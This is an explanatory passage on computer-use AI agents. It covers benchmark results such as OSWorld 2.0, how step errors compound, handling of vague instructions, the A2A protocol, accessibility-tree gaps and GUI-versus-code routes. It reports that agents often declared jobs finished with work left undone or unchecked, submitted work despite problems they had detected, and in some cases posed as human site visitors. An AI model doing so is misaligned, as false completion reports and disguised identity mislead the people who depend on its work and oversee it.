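- a single tool called computer_use, which takes the type of action as an argument and uses the 0–999 grid
- Python programs that move the mouse and press keys.

With everything else fixed, switching from the separate tools to the single tool lowered Kimi K3's average score from 87.66 to 32.72 out of 100 and raised Qwen3.8 Flash Next's from 28.90 to 81.64. Anyone who compared the two models in only one of these harnesses would have chosen the wrong model for the other.

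Much of the loss came from output in an invalid format rather than from problems with seeing or planning. In one task, Qwen had to insert an audio file into a presentation. The separate click tool needed the horizontal position as a number, 780, but Qwen wrote it as a one-item list, [780], and the harness rejected the call. After three invalid attempts, the run ended with a score of zero before Qwen had clicked anything. With the single tool, Qwen inserted the file and saved the presentation in 13 rounds. Kimi K3 lost 34% of all its runs to replies in an invalid format.

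This was a harsh test, because the harness repeated its request without any description of the error. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen the error message, and it corrected the format of its invalid replies within three attempts 98.7% of the time. Most harnesses should therefore be able to avoid these failures by returning error messages to the model. However, 38% of the runs that contained such a correction still scored zero.

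The averages for four of the models show how much depended on the harness:

| Model | Average over 126 versions | Worst version | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.3 | 58.0 | 94.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 75.6 | 14.3 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 72.9 | 9.1 | 92.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.3 | 3.8 | 95.9 |

The four models' best scores are within four points of each other, and the model with the lowest average has the highest best score. These best scores are somewhat inflated, since each is the highest of 126 and most runs were not repeated. But the gaps between the best and worst versions are far too large to be chance. Even GPT-6 Astra, the steadiest model, scored more than a third lower in its worst version than in its best.

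All eight models also did worse, by 7 to 24 points, when the harness showed only the current screenshot and replaced the full text history with short notes on past actions. Qwen averaged about 77 with one screenshot and 85 with three, and did no better with five or ten. Someone setting up an agent should test the model in the harness it will run in, starting with the action format that the model's developer recommends.

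### Longer jobs

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the OSWorld benchmark, but the original OSWorld tasks take a person only about two minutes each. *OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, has 108 much longer tasks, which take a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim on an old reimbursement site. It has to read the company's rules, find receipts in an email account, compare them with bank charges and recover the employee's details from a previous report. A new email may change the claim halfway through.

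The best result at launch was again from Claude Opus 4.8, which completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, with a partial score of 49.5%. Both agents did about half the work but seldom finished a task. Opus cost about $72 per task attempted, or roughly $350 per task completed, while GPT-5.5 cost about $200 per task completed. GPT-5.5 and the older Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take longer than 163 minutes.

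These results only partly measure clicking and typing. The models saw the desktop through screenshots, but they could also open a terminal. Terminal commands made up 25% of their actions, and clicks made up 27%.

Scores had risen considerably by October. Wang and colleagues tested agents on a slightly later release of the benchmark and let them use code and the accessibility tree as well as the screen. GPT-6 Astra earned a partial score of 72.4%, and Claude Opus 5 had the best binary score, completing 35.2% of the tasks. Opus 5's official leaderboard score was about 31.4%, so more of the improvement since June came from the newer model than from access to code and the accessibility tree.

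### How errors add up

Long jobs are much harder because each added step is another chance to fail. If each step independently succeeds with probability *p*, and any error ruins the job because the agent never repairs it, the chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*.

| Success per step | Chance of completing 30 steps | Chance of completing 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 5% |
| 99.5% | 86% | 22% |
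| 99.9% | 97% | 74% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would usually finish a 30-step job but rarely a 300-step one. To finish the longer job as often, it would have to make about a tenth as many errors per step.

The OSWorld results fit this surprisingly well. The original tasks take about 30 steps, and leading agents complete between 79% and 83% of them, which works out to a success rate of 99.2% to 99.4% per step. On *OSWorld 2.0*, Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps when it took one action at a time and completed 13.9% of the tasks, which also works out to 99.4% per step. Agents could therefore be just as reliable at each step on the long tasks and still score much lower.

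The formula fits partly by luck, because none of its three assumptions holds for a real agent. First, many errors are repairable. An agent that opens the wrong menu can close it and lose only a step or two. Real agents should therefore do better than the formula predicts, but they make little use of this ability. The models in *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7% of their actions on recovery and repair, and some detected a problem but submitted the work anyway.

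Errors also aren't independent. In one purchasing task, a chat message changes the rules while the agent is working, and another later changes the budget. An agent that misses the first message can carry out every later click correctly and still buy the wrong things. Other errors, like the clicks on Cancel in MERJ's test, recur whenever a certain kind of page comes up. Failures therefore cluster in particular jobs, which can greatly change how many jobs an agent completes. Suppose that half of an agent's jobs contain no difficulties, and that in the other half each step succeeds 98% of the time. The average success rate is still 99% per step, but the agent would complete about 50% of its 300-step jobs instead of 5%.

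Steps also differ in risk. About 14% of the actions in *OSWorld 2.0* were waits, which can hardly go wrong, while a mistake in the final submission may be impossible to undo. A higher step count can even accompany a higher completion rate. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks with 482 tool calls per task when it could send several actions per round, compared with 18.5% and 191 calls when it could send only one at a time.

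The calculation is still useful for deciding where to check an agent's work. A 300-step job with 99% success per step can be divided into ten stages of 30 steps. After each stage, someone checks the result and has the agent repeat the stage if it is wrong. Each attempt at a stage succeeds 74% of the time, so the agent would eventually finish the job, taking about 406 steps on average. Without the checks, it would fail 19 times out of 20. Checking by stage works only if the checks catch every error, the program can return to its state before the stage, for example from a saved copy, and another attempt might go differently. If the agent makes the same mistake again, it needs a clearer instruction or a different route for that stage.

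## Giving instructions in natural language

A person who uses a program by hand makes dozens of small decisions in its forms and menus. When they type a request to an agent instead, the agent makes any of those decisions that the request doesn't specify, whether it works through an API, a command line or the screen.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an office worker types "move my Thursday meetings to next week" on Tuesday, December 8, 2026, to an agent that can edit a Google calendar. Thursday has four entries: a budget review the worker arranged with six colleagues, a weekly team meeting, a call a client arranged, and a dentist appointment.

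The agent first has to work out what the words refer to. "Thursday" is almost certainly December 10, but "my meetings" is less clear. The dentist's appointment probably isn't a meeting. The call is in the worker's calendar, but it belongs to the client, so the worker may only be able to propose a new time.

Then the agent has to fill in what the worker left out. The budget review could move to the same hour on December 17, or to any hour next week when all seven people are free. The team already meets on December 17, so moving this week's team meeting there would put two team meetings on the same day. The worker may want to skip one of them.

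Next the agent chooses operations. In Google's API, each occurrence of a weekly meeting has its own identifier, and so does the whole series. If it updates the series, the agent moves every team meeting instead of one. It must also decide whether Google should email the guests.

Finally, the agent makes the changes and reports back. "I've moved your Thursday meetings to next week" could describe several different results. A more useful report would list each entry with its old and new times, who received an email, and what the agent left unchanged.

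By hand, the worker would have come across most of these decisions on the screen:

| Decision | In a typical calendar's GUI | If the agent fills the gap itself |
|---|---|---|
| Which entries to move | The person selects each one | It may move the dentist's appointment |
| The new time | The person drags the entry to a visible free slot | It may pick an hour that is free but unsuitable |
| One meeting or the series | A dialog box offers both | It may move every future meeting |
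| Whether to tell the guests | A dialog box offers to send an update | It may email six people, or leave them with the old time |

A form also shows its defaults. If a new event is set to one hour, a person who wants 30 minutes can see that and change it. When an agent picks the length, the person finds out only if the agent mentions it or the person opens the calendar. The risk of error also grows with each guess, as it does with each step in a long job. If an agent makes four independent guesses, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is only about 66%.

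### Asking, assuming and failing to notice

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, sorts their responses to a vague request into three kinds. The agent asks a question, states an assumption and goes ahead, or shows no sign of noticing the vagueness. Stating an assumption is often reasonable when a mistake is easy to undo. An agent that doesn't notice is more dangerous, because its report states no assumption for the person to correct.

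How much an agent benefits from asking for missing information depends on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimated what would happen if agents received the information they asked for. The estimated success rate rose by 15.3 percentage points when the goal was missing or ambiguous, and by 8.1 points when the context was. When the gap was in the constraints, the estimated share of work completed rose by only 1.2 points and compliance with the constraints by 4.5. An agent that doesn't know about a constraint can usually finish the job anyway. It also has little reason to ask about a rule it doesn't suspect, such as that the client mustn't hear about a change before Wednesday, so the person giving the instruction should state such rules up front.

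Agents need to judge when a question is necessary, not just ask more often. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for training agents to make this judgment, asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in one test. An agent that questioned every instruction would have scored 100%, so the test also measured how often the agent was right about whether a question was necessary. CLEAT was right 84% of the time, while some methods that asked about as often did much worse. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studied software engineering tasks, adds that users can't answer some questions, and that excess questions waste their effort and can fill the model's context with irrelevant material. The calendar agent should ask whether the worker wants to skip this week's team meeting, but it can look up the worker's time zone itself.

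### What OSWorld 2.0 found about asking

Some tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* have missing evidence or conflicting records that the agent can't resolve using anything on the computer. The agent can ask a simulated user for help through an action named ASK_USER. The simulated user is another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answers only from a limited set of facts about the task. To validate it, the researchers questioned it at 20 points in each of 20 tasks, and human reviewers judged every answer reasonable.

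In one task, a student asks the agent to help apply for a DS-2019, a document for a US exchange visa, and to check for issues before submitting. The student's bank certificate shows $12,000, but the program costs $18,000. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked for a corrected certificate and checked it before submitting the application. In a run that *OSWorld 2.0* describes in detail, the agent also questioned the replacement, which had arrived in a hidden folder and had the same account number, period and deposit date as the original. Weaker agents submitted incomplete applications without asking for the missing evidence.

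*OSWorld 2.0* lists guessing instead of asking among the main ways that agents fail. This conclusion comes from reading the agents' runs. The scores add little to it because only six of the 108 tasks are tagged for this kind of problem. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 each earned a partial score of about 52% on those six tasks, GPT-5.5 earned 43%, Qwen 3.7-Plus 23% and MiniMax M3 17%. The first three models each completed one of the six tasks, and the other two completed none. The nine-point gap between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 is about half of one task. The scores also cover everything in the task, so an agent can ask the right question and lose credit elsewhere. Opus 4.7 lost credit on the visa task because of a fault in the scoring program.

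GPT-5.5 labelled the behavior of four models across all 108 tasks, and people checked its labels. Depending on the model, in 75% to 83% of runs the agent stopped or declared the job finished while important work remained, a doubt was unresolved or it hadn't checked the result properly. An agent's report that it has finished a long job is therefore weak evidence that the job is done.

### Different results from the same words

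An agent given the same instruction twice may take different steps and get a different result, whereas a menu command normally does the same thing every time. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* by repeating the short desktop tasks of the original OSWorld. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times.

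Randomness in how models choose their words explains only part of this. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed it, two smaller models became more reliable and a third became less so. They then rewrote the instructions to state more explicitly what the final check required. In separate runs they kept the original wording but let the agent retry up to five times, either with no explanation of what had gone wrong or with a specific correction from a simulated user. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed in all three of three runs:

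| Model | Original instruction | Clearer instruction | Retries without explanation | Retries with a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

For GPT-5 and Claude, one attempt with a clearer instruction was slightly more reliable than up to five retries with the original one. Some seemingly erratic behavior therefore comes from the agent interpreting a vague instruction differently from one run to the next. Newer models may vary less. The experiment probably makes clarification look easier than it is, because both the clearer instructions and the corrections drew on the scoring program, which contains the right answer. A real person may not know exactly what they want until they see a result they don't like. Even with corrections, Claude failed at least one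 run in three on 29% of the tasks.

### Assistants built into the program

The calendar agent works from outside the program. A developer can instead build an assistant into the program, where it can use information such as which record is open or which text the person has selected, and this often makes clear what "this" refers to in an instruction. The assistant may need no special access. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat panel added to a website management program and connected, through MCP, to the same API that the program's pages already used.

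Xu, who proposed letting a model insert code into a running program, argues that agents need much deeper access than this. An API offers only what its developers chose to expose, and each step on the screen is another chance to fail. Some requests don't correspond to any screen. Xu's example is a person who asks where they are going on a date today. An agent outside the program would have to guess a search term for the person's email or messages, but code inside the program can examine the stored data directly.

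Xu's design has two parts. A *code agent* reads the request and the program's source code and writes a short piece of code. An *execution sandbox* inside the program runs that code and returns the result or an error message. The sandbox has access to the program's functions, memory, databases and on-screen elements, and is supposed to enforce the developer's safety rules. Xu compares it to eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small user-supplied programs inside the core of the operating system, under restrictions.

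The trial version took only about 500 lines of code, but its failures show that access to a program's internals doesn't solve every problem. All five models failed to show the user's listening history in the music player. After more prompting by hand, one of them wrote working code, but the code opened the library page and clicked its sixth tab, so it was still operating the GUI. Vague requests also remained ambiguous. When asked to raise the volume "slightly", the model o3-mini first tried to add a tenth of the full range. That may be fine, but a person with a slider would have stopped when the music sounded right.

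Part of Xu's argument is out of date. In 2025 Xu cited success rates typically under 20% for existing agents, but leading agents now complete about 80% of OSWorld's short tasks from the screen. Xu's point about data that no screen shows still holds, though a developer could often solve that problem more safely by adding an operation to the API.

### Asking another company's agent

To move the client's call, the worker's agent might have to contact a scheduling agent at the client's company. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for such requests. Google launched it in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. Since August 2026 the project has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP.

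*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains how an exchange works. The client's company publishes an *agent card* at a standard web address. The card describes what the company's agent can do, how to reach it and how to log in. The worker's agent reads the card and sends a message. The company's agent either answers at once or opens a *task* with an identifier and a status that the worker's agent can follow. The worker's agent hands over a piece of work without seeing the other agent's tools, memory or plan, whereas with MCP it would call a particular tool.

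The protocol does allow for questions. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists statuses for tasks that need more input from the user, tasks that need a login, and tasks the agent has decided not to perform. If the client's agent needs to know whether 30 minutes would be enough, it can pause the task and ask. But the question goes to the worker's agent, which might guess instead of passing it on. The client's agent would probably mistake the guess for the worker's own decision.

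Checking the answer is also difficult. Eon, a cloud data company, put parts of its assistant behind the A2A protocol and described the results in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. The protocol didn't carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about where an answer came from for someone else to check it. Eon would still choose A2A, because otherwise it would have had to design a separate connection for each agent.

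Reports conflict on how widely companies use A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) counts more than 150 supporting organizations. It also reports that Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps, and that WeChat is adopting the protocol so that people can start messages and calls through an assistant. The foundation hosts A2A, so these are claims about its own project. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, found that only 5 of 22 AI firms used it in November, and Dougherty (2026), in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, wrote that usage was still low even though many software frameworks supported it. Anyone planning a job that depends on another company's agent should first check that the company has one.

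### Delegating compared with doing it by hand

The main attraction of natural language is that people don't have to learn where to find a program's functions. Dizon and colleagues tested how much this helps by giving 73 students 16 short tasks in their website management program, such as writing a post or finding and deleting a user. One group used only the program's pages, another could also use its natural-language assistant, and a third was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

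| Group | Clicks per task | Pages opened per task | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages only | 9.99 | 2.14 | 48.2 s |
| Pages and assistant | 8.05 | 1.91 | 51.9 s |
| Told to rely on the assistant | 5.71 | 1.56 | 46.6 s |

The assistant saved clicks, but the differences in time were too small to distinguish from chance. People who delegate still have to write the request, wait and read the answer. For tasks that take under a minute by hand, this can take as long as the clicks would have.

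Dizon and colleagues expected people to keep risky operations for themselves, but found no sign of this. Participants sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per deletion task and 0.25 per update task, and overall the type of operation made no significant difference. Differences between participants accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant. Dizon and colleagues call the result on risk inconclusive, because message counts don't measure how carefully someone phrased a request or checked the outcome. The records were also test data, so a wrong deletion had no consequences for the students. Still, designers would be unwise to assume that users will be careful about what they delegate.

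People who delegate a task also don't see the intermediate steps. Someone who finds a user's record by hand sees the name, role and posts before pressing Delete, and may notice it's the wrong person. Dizon and colleagues partly made up for this by having the program open the relevant page after each of the assistant's actions, but that is too late to prevent a mistaken deletion.

Another option is to help people operate the program themselves. The system in *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) alters the live page to guide the user. Participants took an average of 182 seconds per task with this guidance and 242 seconds with a chat assistant, and they rated the guidance higher for helping them understand the interface. An autonomous agent was faster than either. Guidance therefore makes most sense when the person needs to learn the program or is responsible for each step.

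### What to confirm, show and leave to a form

An agent should get confirmation before doing anything that is hard to undo or affects other people, such as deleting records, making payments or sending email. Dizon and colleagues recommend safeguards on the assistant's actions that are at least as strong as those in the GUI. Whether the agent has permission to take the action is a separate matter.

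The confirmation should show how the agent has understood the request. "Move your Thursday meetings to next week?" only repeats the ambiguity. A short preview can settle every open decision at once:

```
MOVE     Budget review   Thu Dec 10, 10:00 -> Thu Dec 17, 10:00
                         email 6 guests
CANCEL   Team meeting    Dec 10 only; weekly series unchanged
                         email the team
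PROPOSE  Client call     Thu Dec 17, 15:00; client must accept
KEEP     Dentist         Thu Dec 10, 16:30
```

One preview like this is better than four separate questions, because people may start approving them without reading. For changes that are easy to reverse, the agent can skip the confirmation and state its assumptions afterwards, with a link to each changed record so the person can check it in the program.

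Some choices are better made with the program's own controls. A seat map shows which seats are free and where they are, and a slider lets people try a value before choosing it. For a visa application or a payment, the agent can fill in the form and leave the person to read and submit it.

For a recurring job, the person can write the decisions into a skill once, for example "move only this week's occurrence, always email the guests, and never change a meeting that a client arranged". Testing the instruction several times on a copy of the data is worthwhile, since one successful run is weak evidence that the next will work. For a single meeting, typing a request that covers every decision may take longer than dragging the entry to its new day. Natural language saves more work when one instruction covers forty meetings, or when the person doesn't know how to make the change by hand.

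## What the graphical interface does not expose

However clearly a person phrases a request, an agent that works through the screen can use only what the program's windows offer. It may run into four kinds of gap:

| Gap | Example | Must the agent bypass the GUI? |
|---|---|---|
| A function has no control | A Microsoft 365 setting that only a command can change | Yes |
| The program never draws the state | A log entry about a rejected email | Yes |
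| A person can see the content, but the agent can't read it or click it reliably | A chart that the program draws itself | It depends on the agent and its harness |
| The operation takes very many steps | Correcting one field in 3,000 records | No, but the cost may rule out the screen |

The "yes" in the first two rows refers to the program's own windows. Another program may show what those windows do not, as a log viewer does for log entries. An agent can also open a terminal window and type a command while watching the screen. It is then using a GUI but still bypassing the GUI of the program it was asked to operate.

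### Functions without a control

Administrators can manage Microsoft 365, a package of office services, from a website called the admin center or with PowerShell, Microsoft's command line and scripting language. Microsoft's guide to PowerShell lists, as one reason to use it, settings that the admin center doesn't offer. An agent that has only the website can't change these settings, however well it reads the screen, and may change one with a similar name by mistake.

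Most gaps like this probably exist because few people need the function and nobody built a page for it. The operation missing from Calendly's API in 2023 was the opposite case, left out deliberately because the company wanted people to book on its own pages. A service can also reserve functions for agents. WhenIsBins.com is an experimental site about household rubbish collection, run by Tom Loosemore, a British specialist in digital public services. The footer contains an invitation for visiting agents to ask their owners whether the bins were collected and, if not, to offer to report this to the council. The functions for this exist only in the API.

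*APIs so good, AI Agents prefer them* (Loosemore, 2026) explains that some personal agents pretend to be human visitors, and that services and agents are now in an arms race over detecting them. The API-only functions are meant to give agents a reason to identify themselves. Because people are unlikely to call the API by hand, Loosemore can require digital signatures or other proof of identity there without inconveniencing people who use the page. Loosemore has no idea whether this will work, but wants agents on this site to bypass the GUI.

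### State that the program never draws

Suppose an accounting program displays "Invoice sent" as soon as it passes a message to the mail server. A minute later, the customer's server rejects the message, and the mail server records this in a log that the accounting program does not display. An agent that checks its work only on the screen will wrongly report that the customer has the invoice.

Web pages leave out information too. A page may show "Arriving Tuesday" when the server's reply also contained the exact time of the estimate and the reason for a delay. Crashes are an extreme case because the window disappears when its contents would be most useful. The operating system may have saved a record of what the program was doing, but reading it requires a debugger.

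What a graphical interface exposes also depends on who is logged in. Microsoft's training material for administrators gives the example of the permissions on a calendar in someone's mailbox, which an administrator can review with PowerShell. The calendar's owner can see these permissions in Outlook, but they are missing from the administrator's web console, so an agent that logs in to the console as the administrator can't see them there either.

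### One picture, several states

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) generalizes from this kind of gap to argue that agents should work with program state before looking at the screen. Let *s* be the program's state and *f(s)* the picture it draws. Many different states produce the same picture (*f* is not injective), so an agent cannot work out the state from the picture.

Let *G(s)* be 1 if the job is done and 0 if it isn't. Suppose two states look identical, *f(s₁) = f(s₂)*, but the job is done only in the first, so *G(s₁) = 1* and *G(s₂) = 0*. Any rule that uses only the image gives the same answer for both states, so it is wrong about one of them. A better vision model wouldn't help, because the information isn't in the image.

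Their example is a spreadsheet in which cell B7 displays a total of 1,240. With some invented numbers, suppose that cells B2 to B6 contain 200, 310, 180, 250 and 300, and that the person asked for a total that stays up to date. Three workbooks could then look the same:

| What B7 contains | What B7 displays | Display after B3 changes from 310 to 330 |
|---|---|---|
| The formula =SUM(B2:B6) | 1,240 | 1,260 |
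| The typed number 1240 | 1,240 | 1,240 |
| The typed number 1239.6, shown without decimals | 1,240 | 1,240 |

Only the first workbook meets the request. A few lines of Python can tell them apart:

```python
import openpyxl
book = openpyxl.load_workbook("r.xlsx")
print(book["Sheet1"]["B7"].value)
```

This prints the formula for the first workbook, 1240 for the second and 1239.6 for the third.

A person could find out by clicking on B7 and reading the formula bar. Yang and colleagues concede that a GUI can often reveal such content in a few extra steps. Their proof covers a single screenshot, but an agent can take more than one. If some action makes the two states look different, the GUI exposes the difference, though not in the first screenshot. An agent strictly needs to bypass the GUI only when no sequence of clicks and keystrokes would distinguish the states.

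Programmatic access also has the weakness described in the proof, that one query can give the same answer for many states. The Python above prints the same formula whatever numbers are in B2 to B6, so the script has to read the other cells as well, just as a person has to click on them.

Code lets an agent check each cell with little effort and get an exact answer. Checking 2,000 cells by clicking on each one is laborious, although Excel has a view that displays all the formulas at once. The agent also has to suspect that something is wrong, since a typed total looks normal. Yang and colleagues add that small misreadings accumulate over hundreds of steps. This is plausible and fits their finding that a code-first agent did much better than a screen-based one on long tasks but about equally well on short ones.

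Excel also has a case where clicking on the cell isn't enough. Suppose B7 multiplies the sum by an exchange rate on another sheet, Rates, which the workbook's author has made "very hidden". According to Microsoft's reference for Excel's programming language, users can bring back an ordinary hidden sheet from a menu, but only code can make a very hidden sheet visible again. The formula bar would show that B7 depends on Rates, but there would be no tab to open.

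A user can get around even this barrier. According to Office Watch's *making excel worksheets very hidden*, a setting in Excel's developer window reveals the sheet. Formulas elsewhere in the workbook can also refer to its cells, so a user could type =Rates!A1 into an empty cell to read the rate. This retrieves only one value, and the user must already know its address. To find out what else is on the sheet, the agent needs code or the developer window.

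### Content that the agent can't read or click

Agents sometimes can't use information that is visible on the screen. Many programs draw maps, charts or timelines themselves instead of building them from standard controls. A person may see hundreds of separate objects on such a *canvas*, but the accessibility tree may show only a single large box. Liu and colleagues identified these boxes as a limitation of TACTILE, along with controls that have a role but no name, and listed actions that don't reliably change anything.

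Long lists cause a different problem, because the tree may leave out items the program hasn't yet drawn, as Wang and colleagues note. An agent that uses the tree to count the unread messages in an inbox of 4,000 might therefore count far too few. Moving content, such as the drifting pop-up in *OSWorld 2.0*, is also a problem.

*WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine the screen with commands and code, describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to display one part of a chip simulation in GTKWave, which draws signals along a time axis. The agent could see the timeline but couldn't control it precisely enough by clicking. It needed the stretch from 1,440 to 1,600, but after repeatedly pressing the zoom button it ended up between 1,670 and 1,720. It then looked up the exact times in the simulation's data file and used them to set the view.

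In another run, the agent had to enter a Chinese name in an insurance form. The harness's typing tool dropped the Chinese characters, and pasting from the clipboard also failed. The agent succeeded by running a command that sent the keystrokes to the same field. A person with a Chinese keyboard layout could have filled in the form, and a better typing tool would have let the agent type the name without any change to the program.

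A model that reads images well can use a chart that is missing from the accessibility tree, and a harness can scroll through a list and collect the items. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, the accessibility data left out a value that the agent had just entered, but a screenshot showed it. Because many gaps like these can be closed within the GUI, another harness or another view of the screen is worth trying before bypassing it.

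### How complete accessibility trees are

*TargetFinder* (Ben Akouche, Nancel and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have to write code to support accessibility, and that how much they write depends on their tools. It also summarizes older research in which the accessibility data was poor. One group could extract the boundaries of only about 22% of possible targets on Mac and Linux. On Windows, another group found 74% of targets, and a third achieved 67% precision. These studies are more than a decade old and looked only at the elements people clicked, so they are weak evidence about whole screens today.

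*Screen2AX* (Muryn, Sumyk and colleagues, 2025) surveyed accessibility support in current Mac applications. Support was full if the accessibility tree contained every element on the screen, in the right place and in a sensible group. It was partial if some elements were missing or misplaced, or if the grouping was missing. It was absent if the tree was empty or contained only the buttons that close and resize the window.

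| Mac applications | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 popular free applications | 36.4% | 45.9% | 17.7% |
| 452 chosen at random | 29.4% | 37.8% | 32.7% |

People judged the applications by eye from boxes drawn over the screen and didn't check whether the elements had useful descriptions, so the figures are optimistic. They are also somewhat uncertain, because the paper's introduction gives a different split for the random sample (33% full and 40% none). Either way, an agent can't count on finding a complete tree in an unfamiliar Mac application.

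Muryn and colleagues also describe errors in the trees that do exist. Elements stay in the tree after a pop-up has covered them, boxes are in the wrong place, and a working button may have the role of an ordinary table cell. Phones have similar errors. *Latent State Estimation Helps UI Agents to Reason* (Bishop, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows an Android screen for which a third of the description the agent received was about elements that weren't visible. Three clickable icons in the navigation bar were labelled only as images.

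The newest survey, from November 2026, covers descriptions on Android. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, examined two collections of screens that researchers use to train and test agents. They counted elements that have no visible text and need a description, such as an icon that the user can tap, and measured how many had one:

| Elements that need a description | 2017 collection | 2024 collection |
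|---|---|---|
| All | 17.74% | 57.27% |
| Buttons | 45.28% | 72.26% |
| Images | 9.62% | 58.42% |
| Input controls, such as text fields and switches | 2.20% | 27.21% |

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich warn against reading this as rapid progress. The 2024 collection covers a much smaller set of apps, which its makers chose for demonstrating tasks and which are probably better maintained. The true figures are also somewhat higher in both collections, since some of the images are decorations that need no description. Input controls can also be named in other ways, but counting the hint text inside empty fields raises their 2024 figure only to 30.99%. This is a concern for agents that fill in forms, because two unnamed text fields can look identical in the tree.

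In the 2017 collection, coverage was no better in highly rated apps. It was 17.61% in apps with an average rating above 4.5 and 19.38% in those rated below 3.5. Benchmarks may make the problem look smaller than it is. The 2024 collection records people carrying out tasks, and the share of icons with descriptions was 9 percentage points higher among those they tapped than among the others on the screens they visited. An agent tested on the same tasks would mostly need the better-described icons. These data can't show whether agents in ordinary use need the other icons more often.

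An agent can still succeed when the accessibility tree is missing data. Screen2AX generates a tree from a screenshot, and on Muryn and colleagues' own benchmark, agents were about 2.2 times as successful with that tree as with the built-in accessibility data. For an agent that can use images, the coverage figures are better read as a measure of how often it will have to use them.

### Operations that take very many steps

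Suppose a company has changed its telephone code and an agent must correct 3,000 customer records. Every record is visible and has an Edit button, but each correction takes four actions on the screen, or 12,000 in total. Even if each action succeeds 99.9% of the time, about 12 will go wrong. With programmatic access, a short script could make the same corrections, and a second could list any records that still have the old code.

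Microsoft's guide also gives bulk operations as a reason to manage Microsoft 365 with PowerShell. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to make a Linux desktop comply with a policy of 12 settings. Claude Opus 4.7 changed one setting in a graphical editor, confirmed the change with a command and then decided that clicking through the rest would be wasteful. It changed those with commands and returned to the editor only for the screenshots that the task required. On ordinary spreadsheet tasks, Li and colleagues found that an agent using commands averaged 9.8 steps, compared with 30.3 for one using the screen.

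An agent could use the screen in all of these cases, so the choice depends on time, money and the risk of error. But long tasks can exceed a hard limit on steps, because each screenshot takes up space in the model's context and a harness may allow only a few hundred actions. A screen-only agent may therefore be unable to finish a job that a person could complete in a week of clicking.

### What only the screen shows

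An agent that works only through files and commands also has gaps. A file can contain the right character while the screen shows an empty box because the font lacks that character. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that program state offers no advantage when the result is visual. They add that a few operations may be possible only on the screen, such as dragging an object on a canvas or closing a dialog that no script can reach. Their agent, which preferred code, used the screen in 28 of 108 tasks.

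The screen can also be more up to date than the file. If someone has edited a document without saving it, the new text is in the program's memory and on the screen, while the file still contains the old version. A script that reads the file will get the old text without raising an error. If it writes to the file, the person's next save may overwrite the script's change.

In the spreadsheet example, bypassing the graphical interface can also leave something out. The Python library openpyxl can write =SUM(B2:B6) into B7, but it doesn't calculate formulas, so the file has no result for that cell until a spreadsheet program opens the workbook and recalculates it. An agent that checks its work by reading the formula back will find what it wrote, even though a program that expects a number there won't find one.

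Li and colleagues list 19 operations that they consider tied to one route, 11 to commands and code and 8 to the screen. They group them by the reason:

| Route | Where the information or effect exists | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Commands and code | In the operating system | Capture a crash record; trace a program's requests to the system; match a crash to a line of source code; read system logs and service status |
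| Commands and code | In network traffic or a program's engine | Read a server's full reply; read a database's plan for a query; follow a live stream of events |
| Commands and code | Inside files | Check a file format's internal rules; produce a patch for source code; write data with fixed types; run a build with several stages |
| Screen | In the picture | See what an application is showing; confirm a drawing error; compare several panels of a debugger |
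| Screen | In the program's response to input | Move the pointer as a person would; set off the events that follow a real click; make the program update dependent data |
| Screen | In continuous feedback | Play a game in real time; adjust a colour or a layout while watching the result |

The table is a useful checklist, but many of its entries have exceptions. A browser's developer tools display the server's reply in a window, and a desktop log viewer can display system logs. Conversely, a command-line debugger can print the source code, call stack and memory in turn, and a model can compare them as text without the side-by-side view that helps a person. LibreOffice can also recalculate a spreadsheet without opening a window. The entries with the fewest exceptions are tasks that depend on appearance or on reacting in time, such as matching a colour or playing a game.

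### Taking one route away

WeaveBench has 114 tasks, chosen because they appeared to need both the graphical interface and commands. Each task also had to be long and involve several applications. The tasks come from eight areas of work, including office documents, web development, server administration and 3D design. About 80% have at least one source in which a real user publicly described the problem. In one task, the agent notices a rise in errors on a monitoring dashboard, edits the web server's configuration file and then checks the dashboard again. In the best run for each task, the agent made a median of 76 tool calls and switched between the screen and commands 16 times.

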